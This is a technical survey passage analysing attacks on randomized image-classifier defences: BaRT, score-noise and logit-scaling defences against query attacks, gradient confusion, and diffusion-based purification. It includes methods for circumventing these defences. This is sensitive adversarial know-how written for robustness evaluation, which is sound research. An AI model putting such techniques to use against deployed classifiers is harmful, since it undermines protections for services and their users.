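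Two further runs on Imagenette tested parts of the attack separately. Aggregated momentum without the new loss reached 23%, but much more slowly. The new loss with skip weighting but no momentum reached 51%. Both runs also differed from the baseline in how they drew transformations. In the baseline, each of the ten draws in a step had its own random selection and order of transformations, while in all the other attacks the ten draws shared one selection and order, and only their settings varied. Sharing the selection and order alone lowered the baseline from 70.8% to 51.4%.

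| Shared selection and order | New loss and skip weighting | Aggregated momentum | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 70.8% |
| Yes | No | No | 51.4% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 23% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.3% |

Read this way, the new loss and skip weighting added almost nothing without momentum, but with it they reduced robust accuracy from 23% to 6.3%. But the comparison between rows is not perfectly controlled, because Sitawarin and colleagues do not give the number of steps for the 51.4% run. The 51.4% run may have used more than 800 steps, since the mean-softmax attack, which also used a shared order, still left robust accuracy at 65.1% after 800.

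The team also tested defences that used only one group of transformations. After 200 steps with 20 draws each, robust accuracy was 8.4% for added noise, 3.6% for lossy compression, 0.8% for geometric changes and zero for the other four groups. With the full combination, robust accuracy was 59.6% after the same number of steps and draws of the margin attack with skip weighting, though that attack used a simpler optimiser. Combining transformations seems to have slowed the attack greatly, as Raff and colleagues had hoped, but the stronger attack eventually broke the combination.

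A separate evaluation shows how much a short attack can miss. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked the original BaRT on CIFAR-10, including its non-differentiable transformations, with a combination of momentum and EOT. At ε = 0.031, robust accuracy was 3.4% with one transformation per image, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. (Their transfer experiments used only images that every defence first labelled correctly, so these are probably shares of such images.)

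The 43.5% is probably much too high. The attack took only ten steps, with ten draws per step, and its μ of 0.5 reduces variance only as much as averaging three gradients. The step size was 0.0031. If each step moved a pixel by that amount, the pixel would reach the edge of its budget only if all ten moved it in the same direction. The attack also used the identity stand-in, which adds a bias that extra draws cannot remove.

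### Does lower variance explain the success?

Sitawarin and colleagues wrote "Key is variance reduction" in their presentation of the work. The attacks with lower measured variance were stronger, but the attacks differed in several ways at once, and the measure is hard to interpret. The team computed the variance of the signs of single-draw gradients and averaged it over pixels. With one draw, the mean softmax is that draw's softmax, so the baseline and the mean-softmax attack have identical gradients at the same point. Any difference in their measured variance must come from the points where the team measured it or from the shared order of transformations.

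Sharing the order lowered the measured variance from 0.97 to 0.94. If every sign is +1 or −1, a pixel's variance is 1 minus the square of its mean sign, so the average squared mean doubled from 0.03 to 0.06. If all pixels were alike, this would have raised the chance that a single draw agrees with the majority sign from 59% to 62%.

But agreement within a step is not the same as accuracy. Let A be the average variance of the gradient for a fixed order, and B the variance of the mean gradient from one order to another. The total variance of a single draw is A + B. When m draws each have their own order, their average has variance (A + B)/m. When they share one, it has variance

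A/m + B,

which is larger, because averaging no longer reduces the differences between orders. If A = 0.94 and B = 0.03, ten draws give 0.097 with separate orders and 0.124 with a shared one. The shared order therefore made the raw gradient estimate noisier, and yet the attack became much stronger. Sitawarin and colleagues call the shared-order estimate biased, since each step concerns only one order. But if the attacker draws a new order at every step, the raw gradient of the expected loss is still correct on average.

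Changing the number of draws is a more direct test because it changes the baseline's noise but not its objective. The next table shows robust accuracy after 200 steps.

| Attack | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy (baseline) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy of the mean softmax | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Margin of the mean logits | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |

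Increasing the draws from five to 20 cuts the variance of the averaged gradient to a quarter but did not help the baseline. The apparent rise to 76.1% may be due to chance. Two runs of the baseline with 200 steps and ten draws gave 73.4% and 74.5%, a wider gap than expected from their error margins, because those margins cover only the defence's randomness and not the attack's. The margin attack did improve with more draws, which fits the variance explanation. But lower variance may not be the only cause, because extra draws also reduce the error the attack makes when it picks the strongest wrong class from a sample.

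A few draws with large gradients may dominate the average, which would explain both why the baseline failed to improve and why the shared order succeeded. A more accurate average would still follow those draws. Sharing an order and then taking signs gives every order equal weight over time, and the margin of the mean logits removes the unequal weights that cross-entropy creates. The attack would then gain from limiting the influence of extreme draws, which often lowers variance too. Sitawarin and colleagues did not test this. Holding the loss and the order fixed and increasing the number of draws until the noise almost disappeared would show whether lower variance helps on its own.

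### The remaining cost

The improved attack still needed more than a thousand steps, and Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand against this kind of defence. The amount of computation also limits the defender, because adversarial training requires an attack on every batch of training images. A thousand steps with ten draws each would need 10,000 gradients per image, compared with ten for ordinary ten-step PGD.

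The team trained with a 50-step version instead. On Imagenette, this raised robust accuracy only from 6.3% to 8.7%, while two adversarially trained deterministic networks scored 37.1% and 33.2%. The team attributes the small gain to the weakness of the training attack. The results for attacks without momentum support this explanation, since those attacks left accuracy at 78% or higher after 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, where the ordinary attack was already effective, the same training raised robust accuracy from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below the deterministic networks' 45.3% and 46.9%.

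### Reusing the same draws at successive points

Momentum reuses gradients from earlier points in the attack. Variance-reduced estimators correct for the change in position by computing gradients at two points with the same random draw θ. A white-box attacker can do this by storing the random seed, because they run the defence on their own machine.

The stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG) method starts with an accurate average gradient at a reference point δ̃. At a later point δ, it draws θ and uses

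ĝ = ∇h(δ; θ) − ∇h(δ̃; θ) + ∇H(δ̃).

The last two terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased if ∇H(δ̃) is exact. If the single-draw gradients at the two points have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of ĝ is 2(1 − ρ)σ². Each draw requires two gradient evaluations, which could instead be used to average two independent draws, with variance σ²/2. SVRG therefore has lower variance than ordinary averaging only if ρ exceeds 0.75, even before counting the computation needed for the reference gradient.

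Recursive estimators use the previous point as the reference. They add the estimated change in the gradient to the last estimate:

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + (1/b) Σᵢ [∇h(δₜ; θᵢ) − ∇h(δₜ₋₁; θᵢ)].

Errors accumulate with each correction, so the attacker periodically starts again with a large batch of fresh draws. The method needs mean-squared smoothness, which is a stronger condition than smoothness of the average loss:

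E‖∇h(δ; θ) − ∇h(δ′; θ)‖² ≤ L̄²‖δ − δ′‖².

Under this condition, the number of gradients needed when noise dominates grows as σ/τ^1.5 instead of σ²/τ², where τ is again the target for the squared gradient norm. Arjevani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

The recursive method has an advantage only when the target τ is small. Suppose L = L̄ = Δ = σ = 1 and we ignore the budget. With step size 1/2 and at most 2b corrections between restarts, the average squared gradient after T steps is at most 4/T + 1/N, where N is the number of draws in each restart. For τ = 0.01, the attacker can take 800 steps with N = 200 and b = 10. Each round of 21 steps uses 200 + 20 × 20 = 600 gradients, for a total of about 23,000. The sharper bound for plain gradient steps was about 20,200, so the recursive method has no advantage at this target.

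For τ = 0.0001, with N = 20,000 and b = 100, the attacker needs 80,000 steps and about 24 million gradients in total, compared with 200 million gradients for plain steps. An attacker who only needs a wrong label may not need a stationary point this precise.

Signed attacks make the smoothness condition harder to use. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a signed step of 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. Gradients at points this far apart may differ greatly, even for the same θ. Networks with ReLU activations and transformations with jumps can also violate the condition.

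*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) uses SVRG to attack several known networks, with the aim of fooling others. At each step the attacker computes the average gradient of all the networks, then makes a series of inner updates, each using one randomly chosen network and the SVRG correction. The attacker then takes the actual step using the accumulated corrected gradients. An ordinary ensemble attack already computes the average gradient exactly, so it has no sampling noise to remove. Any improvement must therefore have another cause, perhaps the extra inner updates, and does not show that SVRG would help against BaRT.

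Wu and colleagues also call their method a variance-reduced attack, but they reduce the variation in gradients between neighbouring inputs. They average gradients at random points near the image to smooth out local irregularities that hinder transfer to other networks. This changes the objective to a smoothed loss, whereas SVRG estimates the gradient of the original loss more precisely.

### Opposite draws and control variates

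Antithetic sampling uses pairs of opposite draws, such as θ and −θ, when both are equally likely. If their gradients have correlation ρ, the average of the pair has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, compared with σ²/2 for two independent draws. Pairing therefore reduces the variance when ρ is negative but increases it when ρ is positive.

Suppose θ is a standard normal random variable and a pixel's gradient is 1 + 3θ + 0.5(θ² − 1). A single draw has variance 9.5, and the average of two independent draws has variance 4.75. Averaging the gradients at θ and −θ instead gives variance 0.5, because the 3θ terms cancel. If the coefficients 3 and 0.5 are swapped, most of the variation comes from θ², which is the same for θ and −θ. Averaging over that pair then gives variance 18, almost twice the 9.125 from two independent draws.

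A control variate is a quantity c(θ) that is correlated with the gradient g and has a known mean. The attacker replaces g with g − β(c − E[c]), which has the same mean. With the best β, the variance falls from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between c and g, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the original variance. SVRG is an example, with β = 1 and the gradient at the reference point as c.

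Antithetic draws and ordinary control variates reduce σ² by a constant factor but do not change how the number of gradients grows as the target shrinks. They are easiest to apply to defences with simple randomness, such as Gaussian noise or a rotation that is equally likely in either direction. BaRT's random choice and order of transformations have no obvious opposite, so an attacker could pair only some of the transformations' settings within a given order.

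## What does noise do to an attacker who can only query the model?

A black-box attacker can't use backpropagation and has to work from the scores the model returns. Gradient estimates made this way are very noisy even if the model is deterministic, because each query tests one direction among thousands. The attacker already has to average out this error, so adding a little noise to the scores may only multiply the number of queries by a small factor. Two recent defences distort the scores more severely but leave the predicted label unchanged, and some attacks need only the label.

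### Estimating a gradient from scores

In this section f(x) is the attacker's loss at an input x, such as the margin loss, computed from the returned scores. The attacker draws a random direction u, with an independent standard normal entry for each pixel value, and computes

ĝ = ((f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ) · u,

where μ is a small positive number. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along u. If the true gradient G is (3, 1) and u is (1, −1), the slope along u is 2 and the estimate is (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. Over many directions these errors cancel, and for small μ the average of ĝ is close to G.

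A single estimate is poor. For small μ it equals (G · u)u, and its expected squared length is (d + 2)‖G‖², where d is the number of pixel values. (The component of u along G contributes 3‖G‖² and each of the other d − 1 components contributes ‖G‖².) Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a variance of

(d + 1)‖G‖².

For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the variance of the gradient estimate is 3,073 times the squared norm of the gradient. One estimate typically lies about 89° from the true gradient, and the attacker would need to average about 3,073 estimates to reduce the angle to 45°.

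Real attacks succeed with far fewer samples. In the tests in *Random Logit Scaling*, one such attack, NES (Natural Evolution Strategies), used 30 samples per step on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to an angle of about 84° between the estimated and true gradients. It still succeeded on 99.5% of images against an undefended network, with an average of 347 queries per success. The Bandit attack reduces the number of queries further by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little between steps.

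### Noise in the scores

Now suppose that every value of f the attacker observes contains independent noise with standard deviation ν. The difference between two values then has noise variance 2ν². Dividing by μ and multiplying by u, whose expected squared length is d, adds

2dν²/μ²

to the variance of ĝ. With d = 3,072 and ν = μ = 0.01, this comes to 6,144. Noise of 0.01 in the loss has become an error about 78 units long, because the attacker divides by a small μ and the error spreads over every pixel.

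How much the 6,144 matters depends on the size of the gradient. If ‖G‖ = 1, the random directions contribute 3,073, so the total is 9,217 and the attacker needs three times as many directions as without noise to get the same accuracy. If ‖G‖ = 0.1, the random directions contribute only 31, and the attacker needs about 200 times as many. In general, noise increases the number of directions needed by a factor of about 1 + 2ν²/(μ²‖G‖²). The dimension cancels out of this factor because it multiplies both kinds of error.

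With a fixed query budget, an attacker gets a better gradient estimate by testing new random directions than by repeating each query to average out the noise, as in EOT. With Q queries, the attacker can test about Q directions once each, or Q/M directions M times each. Noise in the scores contributes 2dν²/(μ²Q) to the variance in both cases. The random choice of directions contributes (d + 1)‖G‖²/Q when each direction is tested once and M times as much when each is tested M times, because repeating a query doesn't average out this error.

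### How large should μ be?

The attacker can reduce the effect of the noise to a quarter by doubling μ, but moving further from x also makes the loss's curvature distort the measured slope more. If the loss curves equally in all directions and the curvatures add up to 100, curvature adds about μ² · d · 100²/4 to the variance. The table uses d = 3,072 and ν = 0.01 and leaves out the contribution of the random directions, which does not depend on μ.

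| μ | From noise | From curvature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 24,576 | 192 | 24,768 |
| 0.01 | 6,144 | 768 | 6,912 |
| 0.017 | 2,126 | 2,220 | 4,346 |
| 0.05 | 246 | 19,200 | 19,446 |

The attacker can reduce this trade-off by querying on both sides of x and estimating the slope as (f(x + μu) − f(x − μu))/(2μ). The curvature term cancels, and the noise term falls to a quarter, or 1,536 at μ = 0.01. However, every direction takes two queries, whereas the one-sided estimate can reuse a single query of f(x) for all the directions in a step.

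Experiments confirm that μ has an upper limit. When Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) increased μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for Bandit (*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*).

### Random noise in the input

The simplest query defence adds Gaussian noise to each input before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported that even a small amount of noise neutralised most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues were more cautious about this defence. They found that NES almost never failed with noise of 0.01 per pixel and μ = 0.01, and warned that testing without letting the attacker raise μ overestimates the protection from small noise.

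The variance formula suggests why. If each pixel receives noise with standard deviation s, the loss changes by about s‖G‖, so the noise in the returned scores is proportional to ‖G‖. ‖G‖ then cancels out of the formula, and the number of directions the attacker needs grows by a factor of about 1 + 2s²/μ². This factor is 3 when s = μ, which an attacker with thousands of queries can manage, and 51 when s = 5μ.

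Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a convergence theorem. Their upper bound on the number of queries is proportional to (s/μ + 0.71)², so it is 5.8 times higher at s = μ than without noise. They infer that the attacker needs more queries, but an upper bound can't establish that. The exact variance is better evidence for a slowdown, at least in estimating the gradient. They also argue that averaging repeated queries helps the attacker little. As the calculation above shows, that would be true of gradient estimation even if extra queries in new directions were very useful.

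Making s much larger than μ lowers the model's accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that noise of 0.01 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while the success rate of NES fell only from 99.5% to 96.3% and its average number of queries per success rose from 347 to 528. Noise of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, and NES still succeeded 88.4% of the time, with an average of 927 queries per success. Qin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the network on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise. They also report that combining input noise with adversarial training raised robust accuracy against Square Attack by up to 23.1%.

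### Wrong decisions in random search

Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model on the result, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. It doesn't estimate a gradient, so it never divides by μ. Noise instead hurts the attack by making it keep harmful changes and reject useful ones.

If a change alters the true loss by Δ and each reading has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν, the attacker misjudges whether the loss rose or fell with probability Φ(−|Δ|/(√2 ν)). Averaging k readings of each image divides the noise by √k. With ν = 0.01, the error rates are as follows.

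| True change in loss | 1 reading | 10 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 1.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 47% | 41% | 24% |

An attacker can still detect large improvements through the noise, but its decisions about small ones are close to random. Making larger changes helps, but only up to a point. When Qin and colleagues raised Square Attack's size parameter from 0.3 to 0.5, the average number of queries doubled.

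A search can also get stuck on a lucky reading if the attacker stores the best loss seen so far and compares every new candidate with it. If the readings were pure noise, a new one would beat n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1), so after the first reading the attacker would accept on average only six or seven of the next 1,000 candidates. Querying the current image again before each comparison avoids this problem but doubles the number of queries.

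### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, a defence published in July 2026, creates such misleading readings on purpose. For each query, it multiplies all the logits by one random factor, drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10 or between 0.5 and 1,000. The largest logit remains the largest, so accuracy does not change, but the confidence scores vary widely. With two classes and a logit gap of 2, a factor of 0.5 gives the correct class a lead of 0.46 in probability. If the attacker halves the gap to 1 but the next factor is 10, the lead appears to be 0.9999, and the attacker rejects a very good step.

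On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with up to 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack succeeded on 100% without a defence, 89.8% with input noise of 0.01, 59.9% with the narrow range of factors and 43.1% with the wide one. The defence's designers also ran Square Attack on all 10,000 test images, and it succeeded on 69.3% with the narrow range and 53.0% with the wide one. They don't explain the difference, which is too large to be sampling error.

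The designers then let the attacker average several readings of each image.

| Readings averaged | Input noise of 0.01 | Factors 0.5 to 10 | Factors 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 100 | 83.7% | 74.1% | 73.2% |

The attacks with ten readings had ten times as many queries as those with one. When a single-reading attack also had 10,000 queries, it did about as well against logit scaling (59.9% and 43.1%), although on a different sample of images. An attacker who averages 100 readings can evidently get much further, which undermines one of the designers' arguments for genuine robustness, that raising the query budget from 5,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate by only about two percentage points. A search stuck on a lucky reading would level off in the same way.

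An attacker may be able to get round the defence with fewer queries by minimising a ratio of gaps between logits instead of the top class's lead over the second. Scaling all the logits by one factor does not change this ratio. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the lead over the second class is half the lead over the third, whatever the factor. Because the paper's threat model has the service return the scaled logits, a single query gives the attacker the exact ratio. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack already includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, but the defence designers' adaptive test only averages scores. If a service returned rounded probabilities instead, large factors would turn most of them into 0 or 1 and hide the ratio.

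### Gradient confusion

In October 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposed replacing random noise with a fixed distortion. For each input, the defence computes how the logits depend on the pixels, then looks for altered probabilities whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one. It keeps the predicted label and limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5 before a final rescaling.

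Repeating a query returns the same altered scores, so averaging them does not help. Averaging over many directions accurately estimates the gradient of the altered loss f̃ instead of the gradient of f. If the two gradients have the same length ‖G‖ and are 50° apart, the squared error is 0.71‖G‖², and more queries do not reduce it.

The designers report large effects. The table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10 with at most 1,000 queries per image.

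| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Logit scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| Square, ℓ2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

Their theory does not account for these results. It considers a defender who answers each query truthfully with probability p and with the altered loss otherwise. After T steps,

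p · average ‖∇f‖² + (1 − p) · average (∇f · ∇f̃) ≤ C/√T,

where the gradients are those of slightly smoothed losses and C depends on p. The designers divide by p and point out that a negative ∇f · ∇f̃ raises the resulting limit on ‖∇f‖². They conclude that the attacker needs more queries. As with input noise, a higher upper bound does not prove this. The defence itself uses p = 0, in which case ‖∇f‖² drops out of the inequality and the theorem no longer limits it at all.

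A second theorem, on random search, at least gives the right kind of bound. The attacker misjudges a small random step with a probability of at least θ/π minus a correction for curvature, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At 50°, θ/π is 28%, but the correction grows with μd. If both gradients can change by their own length per unit of distance, the correction is about 2,450μ for a CIFAR-10 image. At 50°, the bound therefore falls below zero and becomes uninformative once μ exceeds about 0.0001, which is far smaller than the steps Square Attack takes.

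The measured angles between ∇f and the altered gradient ∇f̃ also cast doubt on the designers' argument, which requires ∇f · ∇f̃ to be negative. For ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many values near 50°. For ten CIFAR-10 images, it was around 25° to 28°. At angles below 90°, the dot product is positive and the altered gradient still points partly in the right direction. On a nearly linear loss, an attacker misled by 50° still makes 64% of the normal progress, and one misled by 27° makes 89%. This slowdown seems too small to cut Square Attack's ℓ∞ success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. Successful attacks took only 11 queries on average, against 112 without the defence, so the search may either succeed almost at once or get stuck on a peak or jump in the altered loss.

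If so, an attack built to escape such traps might do much better. An earlier deterministic defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), bends the loss into a wave with many false peaks. *Random Logit Scaling* introduced an attack on AAA called Pendulum, which reverses direction whenever the search stalls. This raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, with an average of 2,946 queries per success.

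The gradient confusion paper also reports a test of Pendulum on an ImageNet network, where it succeeded on 30.1% of images. An attack that averaged ten readings succeeded on 24.0%. Ordinary Square Attack with an ℓ∞ budget succeeded on 33.8% for the same network, so neither adaptive attack seems to have improved on it, though the paper does not state the norm for the adaptive tests. These results are weak evidence of robustness, because averaging identical answers wastes nine queries in ten, and the paper's limit of 1,000 queries is about a third of what Pendulum needed on average against AAA.

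The test results for logit scaling and gradient confusion come from the teams that proposed them, and the two papers share an author, so the comparison between the defences is not independent. The defences also change the probabilities that honest users receive. On ImageNet, the total change averaged 0.58 for gradient confusion, 0.33 for logit scaling and 0.11 for input noise.

### Attacks that ignore the scores

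Logit scaling and gradient confusion both return the same label as the undefended model for every input, so they don't hinder a label-only attack, which searches for the decision boundary using only predicted labels. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges this limitation, and notes that label-only attacks may need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens. Input noise offers some protection against label-only attacks because it makes labels near the boundary vary from query to query.

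Transfer attacks don't use the scores either, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network. If that perturbation would fool the undefended model, it also fools the model behind either defence.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine other defences in this way. Their strongest attacker relabelled the training data by querying the defended model, then trained the substitute on those labels. Seven of the defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, one of these seven was BaRT, which gained at least 12 points when the attacker had all the training data. Against less capable attackers, the version of BaRT with ten transformations usually did worse than no defence, and its accuracy on clean images was only about 48%.

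## Why is diffusion-based purification hard to attack?

DiffPure cleans an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, which causes two problems for an attacker. Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory and time, and that gradient is correct for only one draw of the random noise used in purification. Published figures for the robust accuracy of DiffPure and a closely related method range from 17% to 88%, largely because attackers have handled these two problems differently.

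### How DiffPure works

DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise to the input. With pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the noisy image is

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · η,

where η is standard normal noise and ᾱ determines how much of the image remains. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses an ᾱ of about 0.90. This shrinks the image by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, or 0.16 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The noise in each pixel is then typically about five times as large as an attack budget of 8/255.

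The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps. At each step, its network estimates the noise n(x_t, t) that remains in the image, and the model subtracts a fraction of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise z_t:

x_{t−1} = a_t · (x_t − b_t · n(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z_t.

The numbers a_t, b_t and σ_t are fixed in advance. The denoising procedure above is called DDPM. A common alternative, DDIM, leaves out the fresh noise, so only the initial noise is random. After denoising, an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

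### Long chains, memory and fresh noise

Let v be the gradient of the loss at the cleaned image, and J_t the matrix of derivatives of the step from x_t to x_{t−1}. The gradient at the original image is

√ᾱ · J₁₀₀ᵀ ⋯ J₂ᵀ J₁ᵀ v.

Ordinary backpropagation keeps the activations from all 100 runs of the diffusion network in memory so that it can multiply by these matrices. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 GB.

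The attack also takes a lot of computing time. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, it needs 4,000 gradients per image, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through 100 network runs. Lee and Kim estimate that one such experiment takes almost ten days on an A100 processor, even with only 30 network runs per gradient. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same number of steps and draws on the larger images of ImageNet, and attacking 1,024 images took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

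The third difficulty is that the defence draws fresh noise for every pixel at the start and again during denoising, which comes to about 300,000 random numbers for one CIFAR-10 prediction. The noise z_t does not appear in J_t because it is added at the end of the step, but it changes the image that enters the next step and therefore every later matrix in the chain.

Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by repeating some computation. On the forward pass, the attacker stores the image at each step and discards the network's activations. On the backward pass, they rerun one step at a time from its stored image, multiply the gradient by J_tᵀ, and discard the activations again. Memory therefore holds the activations of only one network run at a time. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds about a third to the total. The gradient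 is exact apart from rounding. An attacker who stores only every tenth image must also reuse the same noise when rerunning the steps in between, because fresh noise would lead to different images and a gradient for a different path.

### Inexact gradients make the defence look stronger

DiffPure's evaluation used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim measured the effect of this inaccuracy on a version of the defence with ten deterministic denoising steps, few enough to compute exact gradients by ordinary backpropagation. Under PGD with EOT, robust accuracy was 70.5% with adjoint gradients and 36.0% with exact ones. Only the gradient method differed, so gradient error made the defence look 34.5 percentage points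 more robust. Averaging over more draws would not have corrected this error, because it is a bias.

The full DiffPure defence had too many steps for them to differentiate exactly, so they computed gradients through a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the perturbations on the full defence. The next table gives the results on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, with 20 draws per attack step.

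| Gradient | Denoising steps in the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | – | 81.5% |
| Adjoint method | 100 | 74.4% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.9% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.1% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.8% |

(The BPDA attack took 100 steps and the others took 200.) The attack was still improving at 20 denoising steps, so exact gradients might lower the figure further.

This explains much of the fall from the first published result. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, say that DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy, using AutoAttack with approximate gradients. AutoAttack was also a poor choice here. When Lee and Kim ran it with the surrogate gradients, robust accuracy was 63.6%, against 46.84% under PGD with EOT, though AutoAttack took half as many steps. According to Yuezhang and Wei, Li and colleagues later obtained a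 similar 45.83%, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) also concluded that the original evaluation had overestimated the defence. For comparison, Lee and Kim measured 66.0% under PGD for an adversarially trained network with the same classifier architecture and no purifier.

A defence can appear more robust just because it is harder to differentiate. Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier, which cleans each image eight times and uses 470 denoising steps in total. It scored 55.8% under PGD with EOT, but the strongest of their attacks computed its gradients through a surrogate with only seven denoising steps. With other surrogates, the same defence scored as high as 62.7%. The 55.8% is therefore a loose upper bound on its robustness, and it is unclear from these tests how much of the improvement over DiffPure is real.

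### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

To separate the effect of noise from that of purification, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use at test time. They tested a DDPM purifier with a smaller network than DiffPure's on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Initial noise only | 45.4% |
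| Denoising noise only | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

Either source of noise still provides protection when the attacker knows the other. The DDIM version adds no noise during denoising, so knowing the initial noise was enough to remove almost all robustness.

The 16.8% comes from a different model from the earlier figures, although accounts of DiffPure's decline often end with it. Under the same attack, with 20 steps and ten draws per step, DiffPure itself scored 56.0%. It fell to 48.9% with 200 steps and 20 draws, close to Lee and Kim's result. The right comparison for 16.8% is the smaller model's 47.3%, or 41.0% under the longer attack.

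Yuezhang and Wei ran a similar test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same budget. Robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with one draw per step, 59.3% with 15 draws, and 23.7% with the noise fixed to values the attacker knew. They split the measured robustness into two parts:

measured robust accuracy = accuracy with fixed noise + remainder.

In their experiment, they regard 23.7 percentage points as genuine and attribute the other 35.6 to gradient masking caused by the noise.

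The robust accuracy that remains depends heavily on the attack. Both teams appear to have used the same pretrained diffusion network, and their defences had almost the same clean accuracy, about 86%. Yet Liu and colleagues' attack reduced robust accuracy to 47.3% with 200 gradients per image, while Yuezhang and Wei's left it at 59.3% with 600. The step size probably accounts for much of this gap. Liu and colleagues used steps of 2/255. Yuezhang and Wei's settings seem to specify steps of one thirtieth of the budget, or 0.27/255, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 10.7/255, even if its gradient never changed sign.

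The lengths of their perturbations support this explanation. With 15 draws per step, the average ℓ2 length was 1.19. Uniform random noise within the same budget has a length of 1.00, and a perturbation with every pixel at the edge of its allowed range has a length of 1.74, so many pixels had apparently not reached the edge when the attack ended. Part of the remainder is therefore probably due to the unfinished attack rather than the noise itself.

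### Why some robustness survives

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves perturbed images further from the clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them back towards the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance between a perturbed image and its original was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards. Each draw of the noise leads to a somewhat different purified image, and all of these are further from the original than the attack could have moved the image.

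Most of this movement comes from the noise. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same image with different noise, the changes to the image had an average correlation of 0.22. When they kept the noise fixed and varied the small perturbation, the correlation was 0.93. They estimate that the noise contributes about 170 times as much variance to the output as the perturbation does, which means it moves the output about 13 times as far.

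With the noise fixed, the purifier shrinks perturbations. Inputs scattered at an average distance of 1.00 around their centre produced outputs only 0.24 from theirs. The ratio of output to input distance,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

is the compression rate. At a rate of 0.23, a perturbation of 8/255 reaches the classifier with roughly the strength of one of 1.8/255. Some images need a larger perturbation than that before the classifier errs, and these are the ones that should survive the attack.

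Yuezhang and Wei used this idea to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand on each cleaned image, then counted the images on which it could withstand the compressed attack.

| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
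| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the three purifiers correctly and are close for two of them. But the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, and an attacker can look for directions in which the purifier compresses less.

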